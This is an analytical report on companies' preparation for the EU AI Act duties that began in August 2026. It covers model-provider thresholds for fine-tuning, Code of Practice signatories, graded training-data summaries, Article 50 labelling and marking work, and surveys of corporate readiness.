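### When a company becomes a model provider

A company that trains its own model above the threshold may be a provider even if it never sells the model. The European Commission treats a model as on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential for serving customers or that affect people's rights in the EU. This could apply to a bank that trained its own large language model to process loan applications.

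Some model makers outside the EU clearly exclude the EU market in their terms. If a company still builds such a model into a product and launches that product in the EU, it takes on the model provider's duties. Companies that download models should therefore check the licence for territorial limits.

Most companies worry about fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on their own data. The Commission's threshold is one third of the computation used to train the original model. Above that, it expects the modification to have significantly changed the model's capabilities or risks. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that many European businesses modify existing models and "should not be unduly burdened" for small changes.

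### A fine-tuning job in numbers

Suppose the retaile­r downloads an open model with 8 billion parameters, whose maker trained it on 15 trillion tokens. It fine-tunes the model on 50,000 old customer conversations of about 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times. That makes 150 million tokens. The formula gives:

- original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP
- one third of that: 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP
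- the retailer's fine-tuning: 6 × 8 billion × 150 million = 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The retailer has used a hundred-thousandth of the original computation and would need about 33,000 times as much to reach the threshold. On one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, running at half its peak speed, the job takes about four hours, and reaching the threshold would take about 135,000 hours, or more than 15 years.

The number of parameters is the same before and after fine-tuning, so it cancels out. In practice, the test is whether the company trained the model on more than a third as many tokens as the model's maker did, which here means more than 5 trillion. Few businesses outside the AI industry own that much text.

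A company that neither knows nor can estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead, which is one third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk. The retailer's job is still about 4,600 times too small to reach the lower threshold. For a model above the usual compute threshold for its class, the fixed figure is stricter than the normal test, so a company planning heavy modification should ask the maker how much compute it used.

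Many companies fine-tune a model through an online service and never hold a copy. When the Commission decides who modified such a model, it considers control over the model's parameters an important factor, so the original maker may remain responsible.

If a company crosses the threshold, its documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary only have to cover the modification. If the model has systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties for the modified model. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would meet the threshold, and said the threshold was designed mainly for the future.

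The retailer is far below the threshold, so it does not become a model provider, even if launching the fine-tuned chatbot under its own name makes it a system provider.

### Who signed the General-Purpose AI Code

Model providers prepared mainly with the General-Purpose AI Code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright help providers meet Article 53, and its chapter on safety and security covers Article 55. The transparency chapter includes a form that providers can use to document a model.

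Signing the Code is voluntary, but it changes how the AI Office supervises a company. The European Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the Code, and it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Other providers must show that their own measures are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point, and can expect more requests for information. Signing does not create a legal presumption that a provider complies with the Act.

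Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports that about 26 companies had signed the Code by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google signed with reservations. Kent Walker, its parent company's president of global affairs, said the Act and the Code "risk slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI".

Meta refused to sign the Code, saying that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Both companies must still comply with the Act.

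In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic and Cohere, and listed xAI separately. Meta was still absent, as were the large Chinese developers.

### How much the training-data summaries reveal

The training-data summary is the best public evidence of how model providers prepared, because the technical documentation is confidential. Providers must use a template that the Commission published in July 2025. It covers the size of the training data in broad ranges, the main public datasets, the provider's crawlers and the most relevant websites they visited, and any use of licensed, personal or synthetic data.

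The bands are very wide. For text, the highest is "more than 10 trillion tokens", so a model trained on 11 trillion tokens falls in the same band as one trained on 100 trillion. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* found that the bands often group very different models together, while the questions about sources reveal differences between providers. Open Future, which campaigns for open access to knowledge, had proposed precise figures, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticised the Commission for accepting approximate ranges.

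For most of the first year, the leading developers did not publish summaries even in this form. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* showed that both gave only very brief descriptions of their training data. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) still found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Of the five summaries it assessed from other developers, only Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed.

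Many summaries appeared around the date enforcement began. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. In July, Maynard had counted summaries for eleven models from seven providers. On 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin counted 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The two counts used different methods, so the increase is not exact, but it suggests that many companies prepared for the start of enforcement rather than the start of the duty.

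By 2 December 2026, AIAL's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, of which the lab had graded 64. Each graded summary receives one grade for transparency and another for usefulness to people such as copyright holders.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
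| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Signing the Code made little visible difference to the grades. Meta, which refused to sign, has the same grades as Anthropic, which signed. Chinese developers have caught up in the number of summaries they publish, but not in the quality. In August the lab had found a summary from only one of them, MiniMax, but by December ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had also published theirs.

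These grades are the lab's own and have no legal force. The Act does not test for usefulness, although the lab worked from the Act's text and the Commission's explanatory notice. Its count of 46 models with missing summaries is preliminary. Fourteen of them are Google's, and Google tends to publish one summary for a whole family of models. Whether one summary is enough depends on whether the models are legally separate.

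OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is an example of a summary that earns a low grade. OpenAI dated it 2 September 2026, the day before the model reached the EU market, so it was on time. OpenAI ticked the top size band for text, images, audio and video, and named its crawler, GPTBot, so website owners can block it.

However, OpenAI names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and does not specify which of its many versions it used. In the field for the most relevant domain names, it lists only categories, such as "legal and government resources". A newspaper could not tell from this summary whether OpenAI had trained the model on its articles. In August, AIAL had found that none of the providers it assessed had named the specific websites they crawled.

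The template may be part of the problem. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about what a requirement to list the "top 10 percent" covers. That could explain incomplete lists, but hardly a list with no domain names.

### The trade-secret argument

Model makers regard details of their training data as commercially sensitive because competitors could learn from them which sources are worth using. Under a similar disclosure law in California, OpenAI and Anthropic also described their data in general terms and left out details of individual datasets that companies consider competitively sensitive, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). OpenAI gives no reason in its GPT-6 Astra summary for omitting the domain names.

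According to the law firm Shoosmiths, the Commission says it already took trade secrets into account when it designed the template, which further weakens the companies' case for withholding information. The template's wide size bands hide how much data a company used, and it does not ask for the proportions in which the company mixed its sources, which may be the more valuable secret. A company that also leaves out the domain names is in effect claiming a second exemption beyond the one built into the template.

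Blankvoort and colleagues add that if small teams can produce a good summary, well-funded laboratories can too. Their evidence shows that the work is feasible but does not settle the question of secrecy. Developers such as the Swiss AI Initiative publish their models openly and have less to lose by naming their sources. A commercial laboratory that lists the websites it crawled also makes it easier for their owners to sue, so it has a reason for secrecy unrelated to competitors.

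## What did preparing involve, and why did it run late?

A company preparing for August 2026 had to list its AI systems, work out its role and duties for each, and obtain marking and documentation from its suppliers. It also had to build labels into its publishing routines, train its staff and keep records. Companies could start much of this work from the text of the Act, which had been public since July 2024, but the final official guidance came only in June and July 2026. The delay mattered most to companies that had to build marking into their products.

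Companies have published little about their own preparations. Most of the evidence comes from law firms, consultancies and trade associations, which sell advice or lobby for lighter rules. The closest source to company testimony is *Making AI transparency work* (2026), the law firm Clifford Chance's account of an industry roundtable held with Amazon's support. Participants included the image-model developer Black Forest Labs, the photo-editing company Photoroom, and the AI video companies Synthesia and Colossyan. The account does not attribute remarks to individual companies.

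### Building the inventory

The first step produces an AI inventory, a register of the AI systems a company makes or uses, with the purpose and owner of each. Suppose the clothing retailer also has an email agent that its own developers built, a camera that estimates visitors' ages, and HR software that ranks CVs. Its inventory might look like this:

| System | Owner | Retailer's role | Retailer's duty under Article 50 | Still to do |
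|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support chatbot | Customer service | Deployer | None | Check that the supplier's AI notice appears |
| Writing tool | Marketing | Deployer | Label texts on matters of public interest, or have them reviewed | Name a reviewer |
| Agent that emails fabric mills | Purchasing | Provider and deployer | Make the agent identify itself; mark longer emails | Find a way to watermark text |
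| Age-estimating camera | Shop operations | Deployer | Inform visitors | Put a notice at every entrance |
| CV-ranking feature | Human resources | Deployer | None | Plan for the high-risk duties of December 2027 |

*Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), a briefing from the Irish law firm William Fry, advised clients to list the interactive, generative, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems that reach people in the EU. That list is enough for the transparency rules in Article 50, but it could leave out a high-risk system such as a CV-ranking feature. *EU AI Act August 2026*, a checklist from DataNorth, a consultancy that sells AI Act assessments, recommends listing every system. This takes longer, but a company needs the full list for the high-risk rules anyway.

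Companies got stuck here because they did not know what AI they used. According to DataNorth, Article 50 problems usually come from tools that employees adopted without approval and from AI features inside purchased software. A supplier can add a text generator to a product in a routine update, so purchasing records won't show it. Companies therefore have to ask each department what its software now does.

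### Deciding roles and duties

For each system, the company then records whether it is the provider or the deployer and which duties follow. The answer can depend on facts the legal department doesn't have, such as whether developers modified a purchased tool and launched it under the company's name.

Marketing software is a common source of doubt about who is a provider and who is a deployer. The trade publication emailexpert warned in *Brussels publishes AI Act transparency guidelines with two weeks to run* (2026) that email platforms with built-in text generators may be providers, and told customers to ask their platform whether it is one. Outside help also makes the roles less clear. The European Commission considers that a company remains the deployer when freelancers run a system on its behalf and under its control, but not when its advertising agency decides for itself how to use AI.

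It was harder to work out which duties applied to which content. The German internet industry association eco complained that companies often could not tell where supportive editing ended and AI generation began, because people and software work on the same text or image. Participants in the Clifford Chance roundtable wanted a clearer threshold for deep fakes. They feared that viewers would learn to ignore all labels if harmless synthetic content was labelled too.

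### Supplier contracts

Most companies buy their AI, so they depend on suppliers for much of what the Act requires. William Fry advised companies that build on others' models to get warranties, backed by evidence, that the marking is present, survives and complies with the Act. It also recommended contract clauses on access to detection tools and removal of marks. The retailer could ask its chatbot supplier for the same assurances, and for confirmation that marking would be ready by 2 December 2026.

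A provider cannot transfer its legal duty by contract. If the marks fail, a warranty may help the provider recover its losses from its supplier, but the warranty is not a defence before an authority.

Marking text caused the most difficulty. On 3 July, four technology associations wrote in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) that companies building on other firms' models cannot watermark text without access to the "inference layer", the stage at which a model produces its output. The retailer's email agent, for example, sends a request to a model over the internet and receives finished sentences. Text is usually watermarked through the model's choice of words, which the retailer cannot influence. The guidelines also allow marking after generation, but that is harder to do well with plain text. The retailer may have to choose a model whose maker supplies a watermark, or run an open model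 itself.

Roundtable participants whose companies combine several models said they had little control over how each model marks its output, so they could not easily apply two layers of marking consistently.

### Labels in publishing and advertising

Labelling requires a routine for someone to decide, before publication, whether an image or text needs a label. William Fry concluded that organisations publishing AI-assisted content would need to document their editorial workflows and name who is responsible. emailexpert suggested that marketing teams separate ordinary campaign emails from newsletters that inform the public, and document human review whenever they rely on it to omit a label.

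Deep fakes made before 2 August 2026 need no label, so a company that reuses old pictures should record when it generated each one. For text, it needs to record the publication date and the reviewer's name. The European Commission does not expect companies to audit their archives or alter packaging they have already printed.

The rule on which images, audio and video needed labels changed late. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), the May draft of the guidelines used the date of publication, but the final version used the date of generation. A retailer working from the draft might have spent June labelling pictures generated in the spring for its autumn catalogue, then learned on 20 July that they did not need labels.

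### Staff training and Article 4

Article 4 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025. As first enacted, it required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others operating AI systems on their behalf, but did not define a sufficient level. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge people need to make informed decisions about AI.

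An earlier version of the Omnibus, set out in a document of the Council of the European Union, would have moved the AI literacy duty from companies to the member states and the Commission. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left the duty with companies but weakened it. Since 27 July 2026, companies have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the recitals, a stringent duty did not suit every type of company and placed an extra burden on smaller ones.

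The main change is that the law no longer refers to a sufficient level of knowledge. DataNorth describes the amendment as a change from an obligation of result to an obligation of means, which is an overstatement, since the original text already required only best efforts.

A company must still act, taking into account its staff's knowledge and experience, the setting in which they use AI, and the people affected. The retailer could teach customer-service staff what the chatbot tends to get wrong and when to take over, and teach marketing staff which pictures and texts need labels. The training should also cover contractors who operate AI tools on the retailer's behalf. The Commission must publish practical examples to help companies comply.

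DataNorth argues that an informal lunch session is now harder to defend and recommends a structured programme with a curriculum and attendance records. Keeping records is sensible, since a company may have to show what it did. But the new wording of Article 4 requires less than the old and does not mention a curriculum or a certificate. For a small business with one chatbot, a short session and a dated note of who attended should be a reasonable start.

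Some AI providers worried about having to train staff twice. The March 2026 draft of the Transparency Code included separate training for people working on marking and detection, and roundtable participants objected that Article 4 already covered that training.

### Keeping records

In the last step, the company puts together a file showing what it decided for each system and why. The retailer's file could contain a screenshot of the chatbot's greeting, the agency contract, the training notes and the name of the person who reviews safety articles.

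Companies that must mark or label content but have not signed the Transparency Code must also justify their own measures, for instance in a gap analysis against that code. The same applies to companies that have not signed the General-Purpose AI Code. eco objected that nobody had set out uniform criteria for national authorities to judge alternative methods. A company could therefore document its choices thoroughly and still not know whether they were good enough.

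### The dispute over late guidance

Companies had drafts to work from for months before the final texts came out. The Code went through two drafts, whose dates Clifford Chance gives, and the European Commission published its *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) between the second draft and the final version.

| Document | Published | Days before 2 August 2026 |
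|---|---|---|
| First draft of the Transparency Code | 17 December 2025 | 228 |
| Second draft of the Transparency Code | 3 March 2026 | 152 |
| Draft guidelines | 8 May 2026 | 86 |
| Final Transparency Code | 10 June 2026 | 53 |
| Final guidelines | 20 July 2026 | 13 |

The association eco called the final guidelines "far too late" in *Only 13 Days Until They Apply* (2026), because companies had only days to analyse complex requirements, adapt their processes and implement technical solutions. It welcomed the guidelines' examples but said recognised standards for marking and labelling were still missing. The four technology associations had already asked the Commission on 3 July to allow companies enough time.

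The Commission presented both the Code and the guidelines as help for companies. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, called the Code "a clear and practical way" to label content, according to eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*. She said the guidelines supported the "smooth and effective application" of the Act, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU publishes guidelines on AI transparency* (2026). She did not discuss the timing in either statement.

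In the final guidelines, the Commission responded more directly to the associations' other demands. It exempted translations from marking, as they had asked, but not summaries, and it added the exemption for closed business settings. It refused to limit the term "deep fake" to depictions of people and things that exist. It also kept the gap analysis, although the associations had warned that using the Code as a benchmark would make a voluntary document compulsory in practice.

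Civil society critics who accused Europe of giving in to large technology companies over the Omnibus were objecting to the wider timetable, not responding to eco's complaint about the guidelines. Still, anyone who shares their view would be unlikely to support a further delay.

The late guidance excuses companies more for some duties than for others. A chatbot notice needs only one sentence in a greeting, and the Act had stated that duty since 2024. Faegre Drinker describes changes to the guidelines on translations, business settings and old images, all of which reduced the work. A company that had followed the May draft on those points would have done and spent more than it needed to, but would not have been in breach.

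Providers had better reasons to wait before building marking tools. The first draft of the Code included requirements on provenance chains, which record a file's history, and on functions to help deployers label deep fakes. By March, the drafters had refined, removed or made optional several such measures, so an engineering team that started in January could have built features that were no longer required.

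However, providers of existing systems had until 2 December to add marking, which was 175 days after the final Code and 135 days after the final guidelines. McCann FitzGerald's *One Month to Go* (2026) told them to use the four-month extension to prepare. eco's complaint is therefore strongest for generative systems launched soon after 2 August, which needed marking from launch.

By 31 July, more than 180 organisations had signed the Transparency Code, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). This shows that many organisations could choose a route within about seven weeks. It does not show how many had working marks or labels, because a signature is only a commitment.

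### Uncertainty about the dates

Companies also had reason to think the deadlines might move. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that nearly 50 chief executives asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. The Commission rejected a general grace period, but four months later proposed to postpone the high-risk rules.

The high-risk dates then remained unsettled for eight months, and the timing of Article 50 came into doubt too. A January 2026 briefing on Mondaq warned that the Omnibus might affect the timetable for the Code. *You Talkin to Me*, a Ropes & Gray briefing, noted that people had mistaken the Omnibus for a blanket delay to the Act. Even emailexpert's attempt to clear up the confusion left out the high-risk postponement, saying that the Omnibus "defers one thing", the marking deadline for existing systems.

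DataNorth believes most compliance programmes focused on the wrong half of the Act, the high-risk rules. It gives no data, but the explanation is plausible. Until 27 July, the high-risk duties were legally due on the same day as those in Article 50. They also involved far more work, so a company with a small legal team had reason to start with them.

Late guidance and shifting dates explain late watermarks fairly well, but they do not explain a missing inventory of AI systems, which a company needed whichever rules came first. DataNorth estimates that most organisations can complete the first six of its ten steps in two weeks, including the inventory, the chatbot notices, and checks on marking and deep fake labels. DataNorth sells assessments, and its estimate covers checking for marks, not building them. If the estimate is roughly right, many deployers could have finished the basic work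 even if they had started when the final guidelines came out. If a company still had no inventory in August, the main reason was therefore that it had started too late.

### What the work cost

There is no reliable public estimate in euros of what complying with Article 50 costs a company. Widely quoted figures for AI Act compliance cover high-risk systems and are not useful for estimating the cost of a chatbot notice or an image label.

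Clifford Chance, citing an engineering post by Meta, reports that video watermarking increased bandwidth demand by roughly 20 per cent in some implementations. At that rate, a company that delivers 50 terabytes of video a month would have to deliver 60. The extra bandwidth is a recurring cost that grows with the audience. The figure cannot be applied to images or text.

For most deployers, the main expenses are probably staff time and legal advice. Providers also have to pay for computing, testing and detection tools. Roundtable participants said no other major jurisdiction required two layers of marking or watermarks in free-form text, so some providers may have to build a version only for the EU. Faegre Drinker points out that cost alone does not exempt a provider.

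### Small firms

A small deployer may have only a few systems to list and can reasonably keep its inventory in a spreadsheet. Small providers have a harder time, because the cost of developing and testing a watermark does not shrink in proportion to a company's revenue. Roundtable participants considered continuous testing and monitoring especially burdensome for small providers. A start-up that pays to use a large company's model also has little power to demand a watermark or a warranty.

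The Omnibus helps small firms only a little with Article 50. Its simpler rules on quality management apply to providers of high-risk systems, so they do not make marking cheaper. The softer literacy duty helps, and small firms also face a lower maximum fine. But firms that needed the guidelines in their own language had even less time to prepare, because the Commission published the translations after the English text.

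## How ready were companies, by surveys and by what they published?

In most surveys from 2024 to 2026, companies appeared badly prepared for the AI Act, but hardly any of the surveys included questions about the duties that began in August 2026. The questions were usually about the Act as a whole, at a time when its high-risk rules were due on the same date. Several of the organisations behind the surveys also sell compliance advice. Outsiders can more easily check company reports and tests of AI tools, though these cover only part of what the law requires. The most direct evidence is a test from September 2026, in which nine out of ten popular image and video tools added a machine-readable mark to their output.

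### The claim that 78 per cent were unprepared

The most repeated figure comes from Vision Compliance (2026), an advisory firm in Zagreb, which said in a press release on 1 April 2026 that 78 per cent of organisations had "not taken meaningful steps" toward complying with the Act. The firm also reported that 83 per cent had no formal inventory of their AI systems, 74 per cent had no designated owner or governance body for AI compliance, and 61 per cent had no process for producing the technical documentation that high-risk systems need.

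The organisations were the firm's own clients, in eight industries including finance, healthcare and retail. Vision Compliance did not say how many clients the 78 per cent figure was based on. Clients of a compliance adviser are not typical companies. They may be worse prepared than others, which is why they sought help, or better prepared, because they had hired an adviser. The firm sells AI Act services, so it gains if companies believe they are behind.

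The figures are also hard to reconcile. If 61 per cent of the clients had no process for high-risk documentation, 39 per cent had one, yet only 22 per cent had taken meaningful steps. Unless the firm calculated the two figures from different groups, at least 17 per cent had a process for some of the Act's most demanding paperwork but weren't counted as having taken meaningful steps. The firm's press release doesn't define "meaningful". The inventory figure is more useful because a company either has an inventory or doesn't.

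On 24 August, more than three weeks after the deadline, *EU AI Act's €35M Fines Hit Unprepared Firms August 2, 2026* (Mills, 2026) cited the same April research as evidence that most enterprises were not ready for the rules now in force. Its summary also stated that full enforcement for high-risk systems had begun on 2 August, although the Omnibus had already postponed those rules. Vision Compliance had done its research months earlier, against the old timetable, and had not measured how many companies were breaking the law, but readers could easily have concluded that 78 per cent were.

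### Seven surveys compared

Other surveys used different samples and questions. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, published two, *Jedes vierte Unternehmen beschäftigt sich mit dem AI Act* (2024) and *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026). The consultancy Deloitte questioned 500 managers in Germany for its *Umfrage AI Act 2024* (2024). The law firm Arthur Cox surveyed Irish professionals in IT, data, risk, compliance, legal and senior executive roles, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Many firms 'unclear on AI obligations'* (2025). Vienna.at's *New AI Rules* reported an Austrian survey by the data company CRIF, the consultancy EY and the conference organiser Business Circle. The most recent survey is from Ethisphere, a U.S. company that benchmarks corporate ethics programmes.

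| Survey | Sponsor's business | Date | Who answered | Subject | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Germany | Consultancy | Published September 2024 | 500 managers who work with AI | The Act as a whole | 48.6% had not seriously engaged with it |
| Bitkom, Germany | Trade association | Published September 2024 | 602 companies | The Act as a whole | 24% had looked into it, including 3% intensively |
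| Arthur Cox, Ireland | Law firm | Published June 2025 | Professionals who decide about AI; number not reported | Roles and oversight | 25% unsure of their role; 38% without clear leadership responsibility |
| CRIF, EY and Business Circle, Austria | Data, advice and events | 2025 | Companies; number not reported | The Act as a whole | 64% had done little or nothing |
| Bitkom, Germany | Trade association | July and August 2025 | 604 companies with 20 or more staff | Whether the Act affects them | 24% affected; 30% still checking; 11% had not looked at it |
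| Vision Compliance | Compliance adviser | Published April 2026 | Its own clients; number not published | The Act as a whole, including high-risk rules | 78% had taken no meaningful steps |
| Ethisphere | Ethics benchmarking | June and July 2026 | 134 organisations, mostly large multinationals | AI use by ethics and compliance teams | 85% had an AI policy; 21% required labels; 11% were "very prepared" |

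None of the reported results covers the simplest duty in Article 50, which is to inform users that a chatbot is an AI. None of the surveys included a question about whether companies had a routine for labelling deep fakes in their advertising.

The late guidance explains part of this, since surveys done before it came out could not cover whether companies followed it. Bitkom's *Ab Sonntag greifen weitere Regeln des AI Acts* (2026), published two days before the deadline, made the same complaint as eco, that companies had in effect had no time to prepare. But even without the guidance, surveys could have covered whether companies told users they were talking to a chatbot.

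The old timetable also makes the survey answers hard to interpret. Until 27 July 2026, a manager who called the company unprepared might have been thinking of the risk-management system its hiring software would need. That system is now due in December 2027. A shop that had no high-risk software, and whose chatbot already identified itself to customers as an AI, might have called itself unprepared in April and been fully compliant in August.

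### German companies and the reach of the Act

Bitkom's survey has the strongest sample of the seven. Interviewers phoned a representative sample of German companies with at least 20 employees and received 604 answers, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. Of these companies, 23 per cent said the Act affected them as a deployer and 1 per cent as a provider. Another 32 per cent said it did not affect them, 30 per cent were still checking, and 11 per cent had not looked at the Act. The rest gave no answer.

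In the sample, 215 companies used AI, but only 138 thought the Act affected them. So at least 77 of the AI users, more than a third, did not count themselves as affected. Some of them were probably mistaken, because the Act treats almost any business that uses an AI system at work as a deployer. The mistake may have mattered little for many of them, because a deployer that publishes no deep fakes and no AI-written articles on public matters has few duties before December 2027.

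The companies that did feel affected may have made the opposite mistake. About 70 per cent of them expected to have at least one high-risk system and only 2 per cent expected to have none, while the rest did not know or did not answer. The European Commission, however, considers that most AI systems pose limited or no risk. Some of these firms may have assumed that the Act affects only companies with high-risk systems, while others may have classified their software cautiously. Only 138 companies answered this question, but the margin of error, about eight points, is far too small to explain the result. The result supports DataNorth's view that companies concentrated on the high-risk half of the Act.

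Bitkom also asked about staff training, which is relevant to the AI literacy duty that had applied since February 2025. In summer 2025, 8 per cent of companies offered AI training to all their employees, 21 per cent to most and 25 per cent to selected staff, while 43 per cent offered none. Only 36 per cent of the companies used AI at all, and those without it had nobody to train, so the 43 per cent figure does not measure non-compliance. Measuring that would require the share of AI users that trained nobody, which the published results do not include.

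Employees described less training than employers did. In separate interviews in spring 2025, 70 per cent of 513 working people said their employer offered no AI training, and 20 per cent had taken part in some. Both results can be right, because a company that trains a few specialists counts as offering training, even if most of its staff never hear of it. The employee survey also included people in firms with fewer than 20 staff, which are less likely to have a training budget.

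Bitkom represents companies that must follow the Act and campaigns for lighter rules, so it benefits from evidence that the law is burdensome. It reported that 93 per cent of affected companies expected compliance to take high or very high effort, and that 56 per cent of all companies thought the Act did German business more harm than good. These answers measure companies' expectations and opinions of the law, and provide little evidence of how much work they had done.

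Awareness of the Act seems to have grown among German companies. In September 2024, Bitkom found that about a quarter had never heard of it and a similar share had begun to look into it. A year later, only 11 per cent said they had not looked at it. The questions differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

### Samples and self-assessment

In June 2025 Arthur Cox reported that 97 per cent of the organisations it had surveyed in Ireland used AI. A few weeks later Bitkom put the figure for Germany at 36 per cent. Ireland's many technology companies may explain some of the gap, but the main reason is probably that Arthur Cox surveyed people responsible for decisions about AI, who work mostly in companies that use it, so its results describe the more advanced part of Irish business.

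Even in this group, a quarter did not know whether the Act made them a provider or a deployer, according to Irish Legal News' *Arthur Cox report finds many Irish businesses unclear*. Headlines reported this as a quarter of Irish businesses being unclear about their obligations, which is broader than what the survey asked. The result is more relevant to August 2026 than most survey results, because a company that does not know its role cannot tell whether it has to build a notice and marks into a system or only label what it publishes. Just over 60 per cent called themselves deployers, and 38 per cent had not yet made anyone in their leadership clearly responsible for overseeing AI.

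In Austria, 64 per cent of companies had taken little or no action about a year before the deadline, although 73 per cent thought their existing AI systems needed a high or very high degree of change. Vienna.at also reports that 62 per cent planned to use AI, for example in risk management, so some of the inactive companies may have had little AI that needed to comply. CRIF, which sells data services for risk management, concluded that companies underestimate the Act and recommended better data.

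Deloitte's survey of 500 managers is now dated, but it shows how unreliable self-assessment can be. According to Tech Monitor, 35.7 per cent of the managers felt well prepared for the Act, while only 26.2 per cent of companies had begun to prepare. At least 9.5 per cent, or about 48 managers, must therefore have felt well prepared even though their companies had not started. Some may have been right, for instance because a bank's existing controls already covered much of the work. Others were probably guessing, since the Act was only weeks old when Deloitte published the results. The survey also found that 53.8 per cent had no task force, responsible department or project for the Act.

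Questions about specific things, such as a register, a named owner or a project, therefore give better evidence than questions about how prepared respondents think their company is. The answers still depend on what the respondent knows. For example, a marketing manager may not know that the legal department keeps an inventory, or the legal staff may not know that it omits half the tools marketing uses.

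### The survey closest to the deadline

Ethisphere collected its answers in June and July 2026, so its figures are the most recent. They describe how ethics and compliance teams use AI in their own work, such as summarising reports of misconduct or drafting internal policies. Written policies were common in this group, as 85 per cent had one. Far fewer had rules or checks to back them up:

- 32 per cent monitored or audited the use of AI tools
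- 21 per cent required staff to identify or label AI-generated content
- 15 per cent required staff to document AI-assisted work
- 11 per cent felt "very prepared" to answer questions from a regulator, auditor or board member.

The 21 per cent figure does not measure readiness for Article 50, which, as Ethisphere itself notes, does not cover this kind of internal work. The Act requires no label on an internal memo, even one written by AI, so a company could leave every compliance memo unlabelled and still label all its deep fakes.

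The gap between policies and checks is more informative. More than half of the organisations with a policy apparently did no monitoring, though this is an estimate because the number of answers varied by question. Writing a policy takes a few days, while monitoring takes continuing work. The same gap could cause trouble under Article 50, for instance if the clothing retailer requires someone to review AI-written articles but nobody checks that it happens.

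Only 2 per cent of Ethisphere's respondents named regulatory uncertainty as the main barrier to responsible use of AI. They worried more about false output and leaks of confidential information. The trade associations that complained about late guidance were talking about different work, since an ethics team that uses AI to summarise documents does not have to build a watermark.

### What almost 3,000 companies published

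Researchers can avoid some of the problems of self-assessment by reading what companies have published. The largest such study is *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, which covers 2,972 companies worldwide. The Foundation is the charitable arm of the news and information company Thomson Reuters. It collected annual reports, policies and web pages from each company and had a large language model fill in a questionnaire from them, with instructions to record only what a document explicitly stated. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample by hand, and companies could correct or add to their own entries.

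Thirteen per cent of the companies said that they aligned their AI strategy with a formal governance framework, meaning a published set of rules or principles for managing AI. Of these, 53 per cent named the AI Act. Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, an article for Euronews, gives further figures from the Foundation's analysis of the same data: 47 per cent of the companies citing the Act had their headquarters outside the EU, and U.S. companies made up 35 per cent of that group. The percentages sound large until one works out the number of companies behind them:

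- companies in the dataset: 2,972
- with a formal framework: 13% of 2,972 ≈ 386
- citing the AI Act: 53% of 386 ≈ 205
- citing the Act from outside the EU: 47% of 205 ≈ 96
- citing it from the United States: 35% of 96 ≈ 34

About 7 per cent of all the companies cited the Act, and the "nearly half" of these from outside the EU are fewer than a hundred firms. EU companies cited it much more often, at a rate of at least 16 per cent compared with about 4 per cent outside the EU. About 109 EU companies cited the Act, and the 16 per cent is a minimum because it is a share of the dataset's 676 companies in Europe outside the UK, some of which are Swiss or Norwegian.

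The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO also give a second figure, 28.7 per cent, for the share of companies that follow a framework. This must be an error, because in the next sentence they put the share without one at "nearly 9 in 10", which fits 13 per cent. Only one of their sector figures, 34.4 per cent for communication services, is above 28.7 per cent, and most are below 15 per cent.

### The U.S. companies in the dataset

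Of the U.S. companies that cited the Act, 53 per cent, or about 18 firms, were in information technology. One in five U.S. IT companies in the dataset cited it, the highest rate of any U.S. sector. Outside IT, only about 16 U.S. companies mentioned the Act as a framework. Technology and healthcare firms with many European customers accounted for much of the interest.

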